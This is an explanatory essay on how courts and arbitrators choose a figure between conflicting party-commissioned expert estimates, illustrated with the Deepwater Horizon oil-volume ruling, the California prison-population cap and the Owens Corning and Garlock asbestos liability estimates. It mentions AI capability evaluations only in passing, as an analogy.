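# How a neutral fact-finder decides between conflicting expert estimates, and what this means for evaluations of AI capabilities

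## Why opposing experts' estimates can fail to overlap, and what a fact-finder may do

In many legal disputes, the money at stake depends on a quantity that nobody measured at the time, such as the value of a company on the day of a merger or the profit a firm would have made had its supplier kept a contract. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) had to decide how many barrels of oil had escaped from the well, although no meter had counted them. One side wants a high number and the other a low one. Each hires one or more experts, whose estimates are often far apart from the other side's. A neutral fact-finder must then settle on one number.

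The **fact-finder**, or referee, is a judge, arbitrator, panel or agency that has to state a figure and is not a party to the dispute. A **party-commissioned estimate** is one made by an expert whom one side chose and paid. It usually has two parts, a **best estimate**, which is the single figure the expert defends, and a **range**, the interval in which the expert says the true value lies. If the two sides' ranges do not overlap, at most one of them can contain the true value, and the referee has no independent measurement to show which, if either, does. The referee must still decide, because one party either owes the other money or does not, whereas a scientist could write "unknown" and wait for better data. A similar problem may be developing with advanced AI models, which developers and government bodies now test separately, but courts have dealt with it for far longer and have left a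 better record.

### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap can arise before any expert has calculated anything, because lawyers choose experts whose views suit them. The law professor Bernstein gives an example in *Expert Witnesses, Adversarial Bias, and the (Partial) Failure of the Daubert Revolution*. Suppose expert opinion on the damages in a case runs from $100,000 to $800,000, with most of it around $350,000. One side will find an expert who sincerely believes in a figure near $100,000, the other will find one who sincerely believes in a figure near $800,000, and the court will hear nobody from the mainstream. A fact-finder who splits the difference will arrive at $450,000, about $100,000 more than most experts would estimate, even though both witnesses testified honestly.

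The effect grows as each side interviews more experts. Suppose experts' estimates follow a bell curve, and each side interviews five experts picked at random and hires the one whose estimate favors it most. The plaintiff's expert will then give an estimate about 2.3 standard deviations higher than the defendant's, on average. With ten interviews each, the average gap is about 3.1 standard deviations. If each side hired the first expert it met, either side's expert would be equally likely to give the higher estimate.

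An expert may also slant an estimate toward the client after being hired. Bernstein distinguishes the "hired gun", who knowingly adapts an opinion to the client's needs, from the expert who does so without noticing. To describe the second kind, he quotes Sir George Jessel, a nineteenth-century English judge, who saw "a natural bias to do something serviceable for those who employ you". Dror, McCormack and Epstein, in *Cognitive Bias and Its Impact on Expert Witnesses and the Court*, likewise warn that contextual information can influence experts whom courts mostly assume to be impartial. Lord Wilberforce stated the English legal standard in *Whitehouse v Jordan* (1980), saying that expert evidence should be, and should be seen to be, independent of the pressures of the lawsuit. This standard is hard to enforce. Bernstein points out that a lawyer gains little by telling the court that the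 opposing expert is paid, since the lawyer's own expert is too.

Experts can also honestly disagree over methods and inputs. In a 2016 case over the price of shares in the computer maker Dell, one side's expert valued a share at $28.61 and the other's at $12.68. The court, as quoted in the finance publication CFO, described them as "two highly distinguished scholars of valuation science, applying similar valuation principles", and said the difference came to about $28 billion. It called this "a recurring problem". According to the consultancy Analysis Group (2019), one reason it recurs is that modest changes to the inputs of a standard valuation model can change the answer a lot, and some of those inputs are guesses about the future, such as whether a television show will become less popular.

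Suppose a factory has leaked solvent into a river, and nobody kept records. An expert can estimate how much solvent leaked by multiplying the hours of leakage, the litres of waste per hour and the proportion of solvent in the waste. Suppose also that, for each input, a competent person could defend any value within 20% of the central one.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of leakage | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
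| Litres of waste per hour | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Proportion of solvent | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Total solvent (litres) | 5,120 | 10,000 | 17,280 |

The high total is 1.728 (1.2³) times the central one, and the low total is 0.512 (0.8³) times it. The high estimate is therefore almost 3.4 times the low one, though the experts differ by only a factor of 1.5 on each input. With five inputs, the ratio would be about 7.6.

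But honest disagreement alone would rarely produce the two outer columns. An expert who settled each question without thinking of the client would come out high on some inputs and low on others, and the errors would partly cancel. If each choice were an independent coin toss, all three would favor the client one time in eight, and ten choices would all do so about one time in a thousand. So a referee who sees every input favor the client has some reason to suspect more than honest disagreement. But the referee can't tell from the pattern whether the expert shaded the inputs or was hired for sincere, long-held views that favor the client.

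### What the referee can do

The simplest option is to adopt one side's figure. In *Kruse v. Synapse Wireless*, a 2020 case about the value of a company's shares, the judge found that one expert had made the best of imperfect data and the other had not. According to the National Law Review's *Delaware Chancery Court Parses Valuation Methods in Battle of the Experts*, the court adopted the company's valuation and declined to compromise just to seem fair. The judge did not have to adopt either side's figure, but under a **final-offer rule** the fact-finder must choose one party's figure unchanged. The best-known version is "baseball arbitration".

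More often, at least by reputation, referees pick something in between. A **compromise figure** is a finding between the parties' figures that neither side's expert proposed. To compare such findings across disputes about barrels, dollars and prisoners, it helps to have a common scale, the **share of the gap**:

share of the gap = (finding − low figure) / (high figure − low figure)

A finding's share of the gap between two estimates is 0 at the low figure, 0.5 at the midpoint and 1 at the high figure. Casey and Simon-Kerr (2015), in *A Simple Theory of Complex Valuation*, describe a case about overcrowding in California's prisons. The prisoners' lawyers wanted the population reduced to 130% of the prisons' design capacity, and the state said 145% would be low enough. Three judges ordered 137.5%, a share of (137.5 − 130) / (145 − 130) = 0.5, and said openly that they had gone halfway. Some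 judges who do this are uncomfortable with it. Sharfman (2003), in *Valuation Averaging*, quotes one who set a company's value at $96,856,850 while calling it "a total absurdity" that anybody could be so precise.

Casey and Simon-Kerr think compromise figures are usually illegitimate. They write that if one witness puts a robbery on Fifth Avenue and another on Seventh, no judge may find that it happened on Sixth. The analogy seems weak for quantities. If two people measure the same thing and err in opposite directions, the truth lies between their figures, and in the solvent example the midpoint, 11,200 litres, is much closer to the central estimate than either expert's figure is. Their better argument is that using the midpoint penalises an honest side when only the other side exaggerates. If the factory's expert had honestly said 10,000 litres and the other side's had still said 17,280,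 the midpoint would have risen to 13,640, leaving the factory worse off. The midpoint is a good guess only if both experts are off by similar amounts, and the referee doesn't know whether they are.

The referee can also choose among the experts' inputs and calculate a new total. Casey and Simon-Kerr describe a bankruptcy judge who had to value a housing development called Colts Run. The bank said it was worth at least $17 million, and the owner said $25 million. The judge gathered the lawyers round her laptop, gave "half credit" to certain tax estimates, took an income figure between the two experts' and set the capitalisation rate (which converts yearly income into a property value) exactly halfway between theirs. The spreadsheet produced $23,940,914.29, which is about 0.87 of the way from the bank's figure to the owner's, although she had described her inputs as more or less in the middle.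 Her opinion did not explain which formulas the spreadsheet contained, so a reader can't trace how those inputs led to that total. Casey and Simon-Kerr object that inputs often depend on one another, so a capitalisation rate worked out for one definition of income gives nonsense when combined with another. They would let the judge decide which expert's model is better and correct its inputs where the evidence supports it, but would have the expert run the corrected model.

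A referee who believes neither expert can fall back on the **burden of proof**, the rule that says which side loses if the evidence does not establish its claim. Posner (2006) considered this rule in *Kohler Company v. United States of America*, a federal appeal ruling. Kohler, a maker of plumbing products, had bought Mexican government debt for $11.1 million and exchanged it with Mexico for pesos worth $19.5 million at the market rate. The pesos were heavily restricted, and Kohler could spend them only in Mexico, on its new plant. Kohler said it had gained nothing, while the tax authority said it had gained the full $8.4 million difference. Posner thought both positions untenable. He wrote that the side with the burden usually loses, and in a tax case that is the taxpayer. But the authority must first offer some evidence for an extravagant assessment, and its expert had not even tried to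 work out how much the restrictions reduced the pesos' value. Posner concluded that the authority "played all or nothing, lost all, so gets nothing." Kohler therefore owed no tax on the exchange, although the court plainly believed that it had made a gain and that the authority could have justified valuing the pesos well above $11.1 million. Deciding by the burden of proof spares the referee from inventing a number, but it may produce a result that the referee knows to be wrong.

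Sometimes a fact-finder must reach a figure even if neither side has proved its own. Shareholders in a Delaware company who reject the price they got in a merger can ask a court to appraise their shares. Glasscock (2014), in *Laidler v. Hesco Bastion Environmental, Inc*, explained that the statute requires the court itself to determine the value, whatever the parties prove. The *Kruse* opinion, published by the Delaware Courts, likewise states that "the court must still reach an answer" if both sides fall short.

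Finally, the fact-finder can consult a **neutral expert**, appointed either by the fact-finder or by both parties together. American federal judges can appoint one under the rules of evidence, but Casey and Simon-Kerr report that they rarely do. Sharfman notes that the fact-finder need not accept the neutral expert's opinion, and that the parties may still call their own experts. If both do, the fact-finder has three estimates to choose from, including one from an expert who works for neither side.

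### What a finding of fact is

However the referee decides, the result is a finding of fact, a figure that binds the parties for a stated purpose. In ordinary civil cases the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, which Americans call the preponderance of the evidence and which means more likely than not. Lord Hoffmann (2008), in *In re B (Children)*, an English case about the care of children, described a binary system "in which the only values are 0 and 1". A court must find either that a disputed event happened or that it didn't, and may not find that it might have happened. If doubt remains, the burden of proof resolves it, and the court then treats a 55% probability as a certainty.

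The standard needs interpretation when it is applied to a quantity, because any single figure is almost certainly not exactly right. One workable reading is that a claimant must show that the true amount is more likely than not *at least* the amount claimed. The largest claim that passes this test is the median of the referee's own beliefs, the point with as much probability above it as below. American tax law has a rule that sounds stricter, under which a taxpayer seeking a refund must prove both that the assessment is wrong and what the correct amount is. The trial court cited this rule in *Kohler Co. v. United States* (2005), the ruling that Posner reviewed.

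Appeal courts rarely disturb these findings. They mostly look for a clear error by the trial judge and seldom ask whether they would have chosen the same number. Casey and Simon-Kerr cite a 1976 tax case in which the appeal court required only that the figure fall within the range the evidence could support, even if no witness had proposed it. Another court upheld a figure "roughly midway between the positions of the parties", and a third was ready to accept awards outside the range of all the experts. The leading American treatise on the subject calls trial courts' valuations "for practical purposes, conclusive". But in *Whitehouse v Jordan* the House of Lords thought an appeal court might be readier to depart from findings that rest mostly on expert evidence. And according to Justia's summary of the Dell appeal, Delaware's Supreme Court found fault with how the trial court had reached its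 value.

All this makes a finding unlike a scientific result, even when it has the same units. Scientists normally publish an estimate with its margin of error, and others can repeat the work. The Louisiana court gave no range for its oil figure, which it adopted for calculating the largest possible fine. A fact-finder also has to decide at a particular time, from the evidence the parties chose to bring and what experts then believe. A UK Supreme Court (2014) speech on expert evidence mentions a medical treatment that doctors trusted for many centuries but that is now thought harmful in most cases. An expert who disputed its value in an eighteenth-century courtroom would have lost the argument, and the losing party would still have had to pay even if doctors later changed their minds.

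## The Deepwater Horizon spill: how a court fixed the volume of oil

The Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling the Macondo well, about fifty miles off Louisiana, when the well blew out on April 20, 2010, killing eleven people. Oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico until July 15, when engineers closed a cap over the well. Under the Clean Water Act, the United States could seek a penalty from the well's owners for each barrel that entered the water, so the government had reason to argue for a high count, and BP, which ran the well, for a low one.

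Judge Carl Barbier heard both sides' experts over two weeks in October 2013, without a jury, and ruled in January 2015. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase Two Trial* (2015) lists six experts' estimates of the oil that left the reservoir, in millions of barrels:

| Expert | Side | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
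| Ronald Dykhuizen | United States | 5.0 | 3.5 to 6.0 |
| Stewart Griffiths | United States | 5.0 | 4.3 to 5.5 |
| Mohan Kelkar | United States | none | 4.5 to 5.4 |
| Mehran Pooladi-Darvish | United States | none | 5.0 to 5.3 |
| Martin Blunt | BP | 3.26 | 2.9 to 3.7 |
| Alain Gringarten | BP | none | 2.4 to 3.0 |

The government asked the court to find that 5.0 million barrels had flowed from the well, and BP proposed Blunt's estimate of 3.26 million. Both sides accepted that responders had collected 0.81 million barrels before the oil touched seawater, and that these should not count toward the penalty. After this deduction, the government's figure was 4.19 million barrels and BP's was 2.45 million.

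The two sides' ranges overlap slightly. Dykhuizen's goes down to 3.5 million barrels and Blunt's goes up to 3.7 million, so a finding of 3.6 million would have fallen within the range of one expert on each side. BP's experts did not fully agree with each other. Gringarten thought that at most 3.0 million barrels had escaped, less than BP itself proposed.

The government's four experts agreed much more closely. Their ranges all include 5.0 to 5.3 million barrels, although they used different methods. According to HuffPost's *Feds and BP Clash Over Barrels Spilled at Macondo Trial*, Dykhuizen worked from data on the cap and Griffiths from data on the blowout preventer (the stack of valves on the seabed that should have sealed the well). Kelkar calculated how much oil the reservoir had lost, and Pooladi-Darvish simulated the reservoir on a computer. Agreement between different methods is normally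 good evidence that none of them is badly wrong. It is weaker evidence here because all four experts used BP's data and could share its errors, and because the government chose which experts to call.

### Two accounts of the flow

The experts also disagreed about how the flow had changed over time. BP argued that cement in the well, parts of the blowout preventer and a kink in the riser (the pipe that had led up to the rig) held the oil back at first, and that the flow grew as these obstacles eroded over at least 35 days. It estimated a flow of 24,900 to 34,900 barrels a day by mid-May and about 45,000 on the last day. The government thought that the obstacles had either never mattered much or worn away within days. In its view, the flow was highest near the start, when the reservoir was at full pressure, and declined as the reservoir emptied, from about 60,000 barrels a day in late May to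 about 53,000 in mid-July.

Over 86 days, the government's total averages about 58,000 barrels a day and BP's about 38,000. The gap was widest in the early weeks. In mid-May BP's estimate was about half the government's, but on the last day the two differed by only about 8,000 barrels.

One measurement made during the spill counts against BP's account. A scientist from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution led a team that sampled the escaping fluid. He combined the samples with an earlier measurement of the volume flowing out, and calculated that 59,000 barrels a day were escaping as of May 31, well above any rate in BP's account. He then drew a straight line from this rate to the 53,000 barrels a day that the Department of Energy had measured just before the well closed, extended the line back to April 20, and got a total of 5 million barrels.

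But the backward extension assumes that the flow was already falling in April and May, which BP denied. If we keep the Woods Hole line after May 31 but use BP's mid-May rates for all the days before, the total is between 3.5 and 4.0 million barrels. This calculation is crude, since it implies that the flow roughly doubled around the end of May, but it shows how much of the total depended on the first six weeks, for which the two sides had different theories.

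According to JPT's *Modeling of Macondo Slug Flow Indicates Lower Total Discharge of Oil*, the engineer Michael Zaldivar testified for BP that slug flow in the riser also pointed to a lower total. In slug flow, liquid and gas move along a pipe in alternating pockets.

### Blunt's calculation

Blunt's method mostly avoided the question of timing. It is called **material balance**, and it works out how much oil left the reservoir from what happened to the reservoir itself. Oil in deep rock is under enormous pressure. When a well opens, the pressure falls, the fluids expand and the rock squeezes in on them, and this pushes oil out. The amount depends on how much oil the well can draw on, how much the rock and fluids change in volume as the pressure changes, and how far the pressure fell:

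oil released = connected oil × compressibility × pressure drop

Curtis Whitson, who analysed the oil for BP, explained in a lecture, *Technology used to Quantify Oil Released in Deepwater Horizon (Macondo) Blowout* (2014), that this helps because the method depends only on the total produced by the end of the blowout, not on how the rate varied along the way. The expert needs the flow rate only to estimate the final pressure, and then only the rate at the end.

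All three inputs required more than a simple measurement. For the connected oil, Blunt started with the size of the whole reservoir, which he got from seismic data collected before the drilling. Faults and breaks in the rock cut some of that oil off from the well, so he estimated how much the well could reach by working out how far a pressure signal travelled from it before hitting the reservoir's boundaries. This calculation depends heavily on the rock's permeability, which is how easily oil flows through it. He estimated that there were 112 million barrels of connected oil.

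Blunt needed a similar chain of estimates for the pressure drop. BP had measured the initial pressure on April 12, eight days before the blowout. After engineers capped the well, the pressure was still recovering when they cemented it and could no longer monitor the pressure, so Blunt had to predict where it would have settled. His readings also came from the cap near the seabed, so he had to convert them to the pressure far below in the reservoir. He estimated a drop of 1,367 pounds per square inch (psi).

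The third input, compressibility, is where the printed ruling goes wrong. Barbier gave Blunt's value as 6.35 microsips, where one microsip is a change in volume of one part in a million for each psi. Multiplying the three printed values gives:

112 million × 0.00000635 × 1,367 ≈ 0.97 million barrels

This is less than a third of the 3.26 million that Blunt reported, probably because 6.35 came from tests on rock samples and describes only the rock, while the formula needs the rock and the fluids together. Whitson's version of the equation adds a fluid term to the rock term. The government's scientists did the same. Hsieh (2010), in *Computer Simulation of Reservoir Depletion and Oil Flow from the Macondo Well*, added separate terms for oil, water and rock.

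Neither Whitson nor Hsieh gives a value for the missing term. Hsieh had one, but government rules prevented him from publishing BP's proprietary data. Blunt's expert report should contain it, but a search did not find the report. The term can still be calculated from the other figures. 112 million barrels and 1,367 psi yield 3.26 million barrels only if the total compressibility is about 21.3 microsips, which leaves about 14.9 for the fluids.

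The omission matters because the rock value was perhaps the most contested input in the trial. The government argued for 12 microsips instead of 6.35. If 6.35 were the whole compressibility, as the ruling implies, using 12 would almost double Blunt's estimate, from 3.26 million barrels to about 6.2 million, more than any expert on either side thought possible. With the fluid term included, the same change raises the total compressibility only from 21.3 to 26.9 microsips, and the estimate to about 4.13 million barrels.

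The government pointed out that BP had used 12 during the spill and had called it the "most likely" case. It also criticized the laboratory tests behind BP's lower figure, which used small samples cut from the side of the well. According to the government, 21 of the 44 samples were too fragile to test, so the laboratory tested rock from the stronger remainder, and strong rock compresses less. The laboratory measured the compressibility of only three samples, which represented less than one percent of the reservoir's thickness at the well. It also squeezed them in a different direction from the reservoir's compaction, even though the rock's properties varied with direction.

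These objections seem to be strong reasons to think that 6.35 was too low, but they do little to show that the right number was 12. The laboratory had at least tested rock from this reservoir. According to HuffPost's *BP rests its case in Gulf spill trial's barrel-counting segment*, the BP reservoir engineer Robert Merrill testified that his team had used 6 microsips in its modelling early in the spill, so BP had not invented a low value for the trial.

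The parties also argued over what counts as a barrel. The law defines one as 42 gallons at 60 degrees Fahrenheit, and the parties agreed to measure it at surface pressure. Oil from this depth shrinks as it rises because gas bubbles out of it, and how much it shrinks depends on how the pressure drops. Whitson reported that laboratories got 43 barrels at the surface from every 100 in the reservoir when they released the pressure in one stage, and 47 when they released it in four. Blunt used the single-stage process. Whitson's computer model of oil rising through the ocean also gave about 43, which supports Blunt's choice, though both experts were working for BP.

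Replacing Blunt's inputs one after another shows how much such choices can change the estimate. The last row uses Hsieh's simulation, in which the pressure fell by 1,550 psi.

| Inputs | Oil released (million barrels) |
|---|---|
| Blunt's own | 3.26 |
| Rock compressibility of 12 instead of 6.35 | 4.13 |
| Also 47 surface barrels per 100 instead of 43 | 4.51 |
| Also a pressure drop of 1,550 psi instead of 1,367 | 5.11 |

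Three changes, none of them outlandish, raise BP's estimate to slightly above the government's. The changes compound as they did in the solvent example, this time with real numbers. Kelkar did something similar at the trial, using a competing version of material balance with different values for some inputs, although this table does not reconstruct his calculation.

It also overstates how freely one can swap the inputs. In the flow equation that Hsieh used, a pressure change spreads more slowly if the rock and fluids are more compressible. If Blunt's compressibility was too low, then the pressure signal he analysed had travelled a shorter distance than he thought, and the well was drawing on less oil than 112 million barrels. Raising the compressibility would increase the estimate of the spill, but the smaller volume of connected oil would offset part of that increase. A judge who replaced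 6.35 with 12 and changed nothing else might therefore overestimate the spill, an example of what Casey and Simon-Kerr warn can happen when inputs from different experts' models are mixed.

### The finding

Barbier did not say whether he had replaced anything, which rock value he believed, or whose account of the flow was right. He presented Blunt's calculation as an illustration of the evidence and wrote, "Each side ably demonstrated the shortcomings of the other's evidence." In the next paragraph, he found that 4.0 million barrels had left the reservoir and that, after the agreed deduction, 3.19 million had entered the Gulf.

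The court's figure of 4.0 million barrels is a compromise, with a share of the gap of (4.0 − 3.26) / (5.0 − 3.26), or about 0.43. It lies inside only one of the six experts' ranges, Dykhuizen's, which was the widest. The government's other three experts put the volume higher, and both of BP's put it lower.

Several calculations give 4.0 million barrels or close to it, so the figure alone doesn't show how the judge reached it. Blunt's calculation gives exactly 4.0 million with a rock value of about 11.2 microsips. The midpoint between the parties' proposals is 4.13 million, and accepting the government's rock value and BP's other inputs gives the same number. Averaging each side's best estimates, using the middle of the range for any expert who gave none, produces 5.03 million for the government and 2.98 million for BP, with a midpoint of 4.00 million. But with six experts and a dozen published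 numbers, anyone who tries enough formulas will find one that fits. The judge could have reached 4.0 million by carefully resolving every technical dispute or by simply going roughly halfway between the parties.

A figure in between was sensible if Barbier thought both sides had skewed their inputs, with BP's rock value too low and the government's too high. If he instead thought one side was basically right but couldn't tell which, 4.0 million was probably wrong, by about 0.7 million barrels if BP was right and by 1.0 million if the government was. The usual standard of proof would not have led him to 4.0 million unless he was almost evenly split between the two accounts. If he thought the government's account was even 55% likely, the median of his beliefs would have fallen among the government's estimates, most of which start well above 4.0 million.

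Barbier would have had difficulty giving a range instead of a single figure. In a case over a smaller spill by the oil company Citgo, a trial judge had to estimate how much the company had gained by skipping maintenance, which was one factor in setting the penalty. He put the gain between $719 and $83 million. The Fifth Circuit, the appeal court that also reviews Barbier's decisions, threw out the penalty because such a wide range made the factor meaningless and the penalty harder to review. The court required only a "reasonable approximation", and Barbier's figure of 4.0 million barrels at least has that form. But he gave no reasoning for it that an appeal judge could have checked.

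### What the number was worth

The maximum penalty depended on the volume of oil spilled. Barbier had already found BP grossly negligent, so the Clean Water Act allowed up to $4,300 a barrel.

| Whose volume | Barrels discharged | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| BP | 2.45 million | $10.5 billion |
| Court | 3.19 million | $13.7 billion |
| United States | 4.19 million | $18.0 billion |

Each 100,000 barrels added $430 million to the maximum penalty, and the parties' proposals were about $7.5 billion apart. The earlier finding that BP was grossly negligent had an even larger effect. Without it, the maximum would have been $1,100 a barrel, or about $3.5 billion at the court's volume, roughly $10 billion less.

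These were maximums, and BP might have paid far less. The judge had to consider eight factors, including the seriousness of the spill, the company's culpability and its efforts to limit the damage. An eight-day trial on these factors began five days after the ruling on volume. By February 2015, an appeal of that ruling had reached the Fifth Circuit. The government and BP then reached a tentative settlement. In his *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Penalty Phase* (November 2015), Barbier wrote that without the settlement he would have been inclined to reduce BP's penalty significantly because of its efforts to limit the damage.

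The settlement left him with one defendant, Anadarko Petroleum, which had owned a quarter of the well but had not run it. He had already held that Anadarko was not negligent, so its maximum penalty was $1,100 a barrel. He chose $50 a barrel, which came to $159.5 million for 3.19 million barrels. At that rate, the penalty would have been $122.5 million with BP's volume and $209.5 million with the government's. But he checked the total against the $90 million that another minority owner, MOEX, had paid in a settlement, so with a different volume he might have chosen a different rate and arrived at a similar total.

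In the November ruling, Barbier used his volume to describe how serious the spill was, as well as for penalties. He calculated that the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, at about 257,000 barrels, had been one-twelfth the size of Deepwater Horizon. With the government's volume it would have been about one-sixteenth, and with BP's between one-ninth and one-tenth.

### Which volume scientists have used

In August 2010, years before the trial, government scientists estimated that about 4.9 million barrels had escaped, and the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* (2011) left this estimate unchanged. Hsieh's simulation gave 4.92 million, which he considered accurate to within 10%, or roughly 4.4 to 5.4 million. The court's figure of 4.0 million is about 19% below his estimate and well outside that range.

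But the range may be too narrow. Hsieh tested his model by changing each property of the rock and fluids by 25% (10% for the oil's density) and refitting the model each time. His results changed by between 0% and 25%, and he judged the overall uncertainty to be 10%. The parties' rock values differed by much more than he had allowed for, since 6.35 is 47% below 12. Hsieh also assumed that the resistance to flow inside the well stayed the same throughout the spill, which BP disputed.

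Other methods gave similar answers. In *Oil Release from Macondo Well MC252 Following the Deepwater Horizon Accident* (2012), Griffiths, later one of the government's experts, calculated the flow from pressures at the blowout preventer. NOAA, the U.S. agency for oceans and the atmosphere, described an estimate from chemical measurements of 8,900 to 13,300 tons of oil and gas a day, compared with the official range of 10,000 to 12,700 tons. In *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* (2012), McNutt, Camilli and colleagues compared observations of the leaking well with a model based on pressure readings after its closure. They concluded that 50,000 to 70,000 barrels a day had escaped, with the rate "perhaps modestly decreasing" over time, and that the total was about 5.0 million barrels.

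This agreement is better evidence than the agreement among the government's four witnesses, because the work was peer reviewed and some of it used measurements from outside the reservoir. But the work was not independent of the government. McNutt led both the U.S. Geological Survey and the group that estimated the flow during the spill, and her co-authors included Hsieh, who later testified for the United States about his model, though not as an expert.

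Too few later uses of these numbers have turned up to show a pattern. Shortly before the ruling, the review *Microbial transformation of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* put the discharge at 4.1 to 4.4 million barrels, a range that includes the government's volume after the deduction. A University of Texas at Austin page about a 2019 study gives the amount spilled into the Gulf as "about 4 million barrels". That might be the government's 4.19 million, rounded, or the court's 4.0 million, although the court's figure included the oil that responders had collected.

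*Anomalously High Recruitment of the 2010 Gulf Menhaden (Brevoortia patronus) Year Class*, a 2017 paper on young fish, relied on McNutt and colleagues two years after the ruling. It used a figure of 330,000 cubic metres, or about 2.1 million barrels, for the oil that reached the surface. The court's finding could not have supplied this figure because it was only a total. McNutt and colleagues had also estimated where the oil went, and concluded that just over 2 million barrels stayed in the deep sea. Subtracting that from the court's 3.19 million would leave only about 1.2 million barrels for the surface, so a biologist who wanted to use the court's total would first have to re-estimate how much oil had stayed below.

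## Five other rulings on disputed quantities

Barbier never explained how he got from the evidence to 4.0 million barrels. Referees in other disputes have explained more, and their methods differ a lot. The California prison judges openly split the difference, while a bankruptcy judge in North Carolina adopted one side's figure unchanged.

### A prison cap set at the midpoint

In 2009 California's prisons held nearly twice as many people as they were designed for. After a fourteen-day trial, a panel of three federal judges found that overcrowding was the primary cause of unconstitutionally poor medical and mental health care, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Three Judge District Court Summary* (2009). The judges capped the population at 137.5% of design capacity, between the prisoners' figure of 130% and the state's 145%.

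Mentor (2009), in *Federal Three-Judge Panel Orders California To Reduce Prison Population By 44,000 Prisoners*, gave the design capacity as 79,828, so each percentage point represented about 800 people. The prisoners' cap would have allowed about 103,800 people, the state's 115,800 and the court's 109,800. The two sides were about 12,000 people apart. Even the state's cap would have required a cut of roughly 36,000, so the sides disagreed about only a quarter of the reduction the prisoners wanted.

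The state's 145% was the wardens' estimate of the most people the prisons could hold and still function. Casey and Simon-Kerr trace the 130% figure to internal state documents too. If neither number began with a hired expert, the usual objection that midpoints reward exaggeration has less force. A better objection is that the two numbers are estimates of different things, because the prisoners' lawyers were saying how far the population had to fall for the medical system to work. That level need not lie between the two numbers.

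The cap was also a remedy rather than a finding about a past event. Federal law forbids a court to order a larger reduction than the violation requires, which favors the highest cap that would work. In its *Order to Reduce Prison Population* (2010), the three-judge court said that 137.5% was "narrowly drawn". The rule could explain a figure above 130% if the judges thought that 130% might be stricter than necessary and that 145% was not strict enough, but it doesn't explain the choice of the exact midpoint. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the cap by five votes to four in *Brown v. Plata* (2011). Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that no scientific tool could determine the precise reduction needed, and that the judges had been as precise as the record allowed.

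The judges had set interim limits of 167%, 155% and 147% at six-month intervals before the final 137.5% (*Coleman v. Schwarzenegger*, US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2010). After the state lost its appeal, the final deadline became June 27, 2013. The court later extended it more than once, and California got below the cap in early 2015. Even then, nobody could say whether 137.5% had been the right number, because the quality of care also depended on staff and money.

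### Two estimates of asbestos liability

When a company with asbestos liabilities goes bankrupt, the court has to estimate how much it owes for asbestos diseases. Many people who are sick have not yet sued, and others won't fall ill for decades. The company can't pay everyone in full, so a larger estimate leaves less for banks and other creditors.

Owens Corning made an insulation material called Kaylo that gave off a lot of asbestos dust. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2000, about 188,000 claims were pending, of which it had tentatively settled 60,000. Fullam (2005), in *Owens Corning v. Credit Suisse First Boston*, had to estimate what all pending and future claims were worth, and heard four experts:

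| Expert | Side relying on the expert | Estimate | Fullam's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson | Asbestos claimants | $11.1 billion | Treated a temporary surge in claims as lasting |
| Rabinovitz | Asbestos claimants | $8.15 billion | Probably a little too high |
| Vasquez | Banks (originally the company's expert) | $6.5 to $6.8 billion | Probably a little too low |
| Dunbar | Banks | $2.08 billion | Chose every assumption that lowered the estimate |

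The experts disagreed mainly about how far the company's past claims could be used to predict its future ones. Owens Corning had resolved more than 330,000 claims before its bankruptcy, so it had plenty of data on what claims cost. But the banks showed that some of those costs were unlikely to recur. Lawyers had filed huge numbers of cases in places known for generous juries, and mass X-ray screenings had produced thousands of claims from people without symptoms. Each side had also picked doctors whose readings of X-rays for asbestosis tended to favor it, which skewed the data before the four estimators began work.

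Fullam then considered how each expert had handled these problems. Dunbar thought only about 17,000 (13%) of the 128,000 unsettled claims would deserve payment, which Fullam couldn't reconcile with the company's history. Peterson expected claims to rise sharply for five more years because they had surged during a settlement program, although everyone else thought the surge was temporary. Fullam found Rabinovitz and Vasquez about equally persuasive. He thought Rabinovitz had allowed too little for the aging of the population. Vasquez had earlier estimated the same liability for the company's financial reports, where it was proper to use the lowest plausible figure, and Fullam suspected Vasquez was reluctant to move far from that estimate.

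This is a better argument for a compromise figure than the California judges gave, because Fullam had reasons to think these two experts had erred in opposite directions. Fullam chose $7 billion, which is 55% of the way from Dunbar's estimate to Peterson's, but only 15% of the way from Vasquez's upper figure to Rabinovitz's.

Fullam didn't say why he chose a figure so close to Vasquez's. He wrote that he preferred to avoid specific calculations because "it is important that we not pretend to have achieved mathematical accuracy." The plain average of the four estimates, taking the middle of Vasquez's range, is $6.995 billion, almost exactly Fullam's $7 billion. That may be a coincidence, since an average would give a quarter of the weight to Dunbar, whom Fullam hardly believed. The opinion is also unclear about which claims the figure covers. Fullam described the experts' estimates as covering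 claims "which have not yet been resolved", but said that his $7 billion included the 60,000 tentatively settled ones. If the experts had left those out, his figure for the remaining claims was below $7 billion, and perhaps below Vasquez's.

The trade publication GlassOnline described the ruling as a baseline for negotiating the company's reorganization plan. The New York Sun's *Owens Corning Asbestos Hearings Start* reported that before the hearing, the company and the asbestos claimants had reached a preliminary compromise that put the liability at $16 billion. That is more than twice Fullam's figure and well above even Peterson's, though it may have included a subsidiary, Fibreboard, that the experts left out. The other creditors would have received about 38.5% of their $3.2 billion, so they had good reason to want a judge to decide. Owens Corning left bankruptcy in 2006.

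Nine years after Fullam's ruling, Judge Hodges faced a similar question in *In re Garlock Sealing Technologies, LLC* (2014) and rejected the kind of evidence on which Fullam had mostly relied. Garlock made asbestos gaskets, which seal the joints between pipes. It went bankrupt in 2010 facing more than 4,000 claims for mesothelioma, a fatal cancer of the lining of the lungs. Hodges heard 29 witnesses over seventeen days. Garlock estimated its liability for present and future mesothelioma claims at about $125 million, and the claimants' representatives estimated it at $1 billion to $1.3 billion.

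Most of this gap came from a disagreement about what to measure. The claimants' experts projected Garlock's past settlements into the future. Garlock's side estimated what the claimants would win if courts decided their cases on the merits. Garlock could sensibly settle claims it would probably defeat, because its average settlement was $75,000, far less than the cost of preparing and winning a trial. Hodges compared the settlement approach to valuing a debt by the cost of collecting it.

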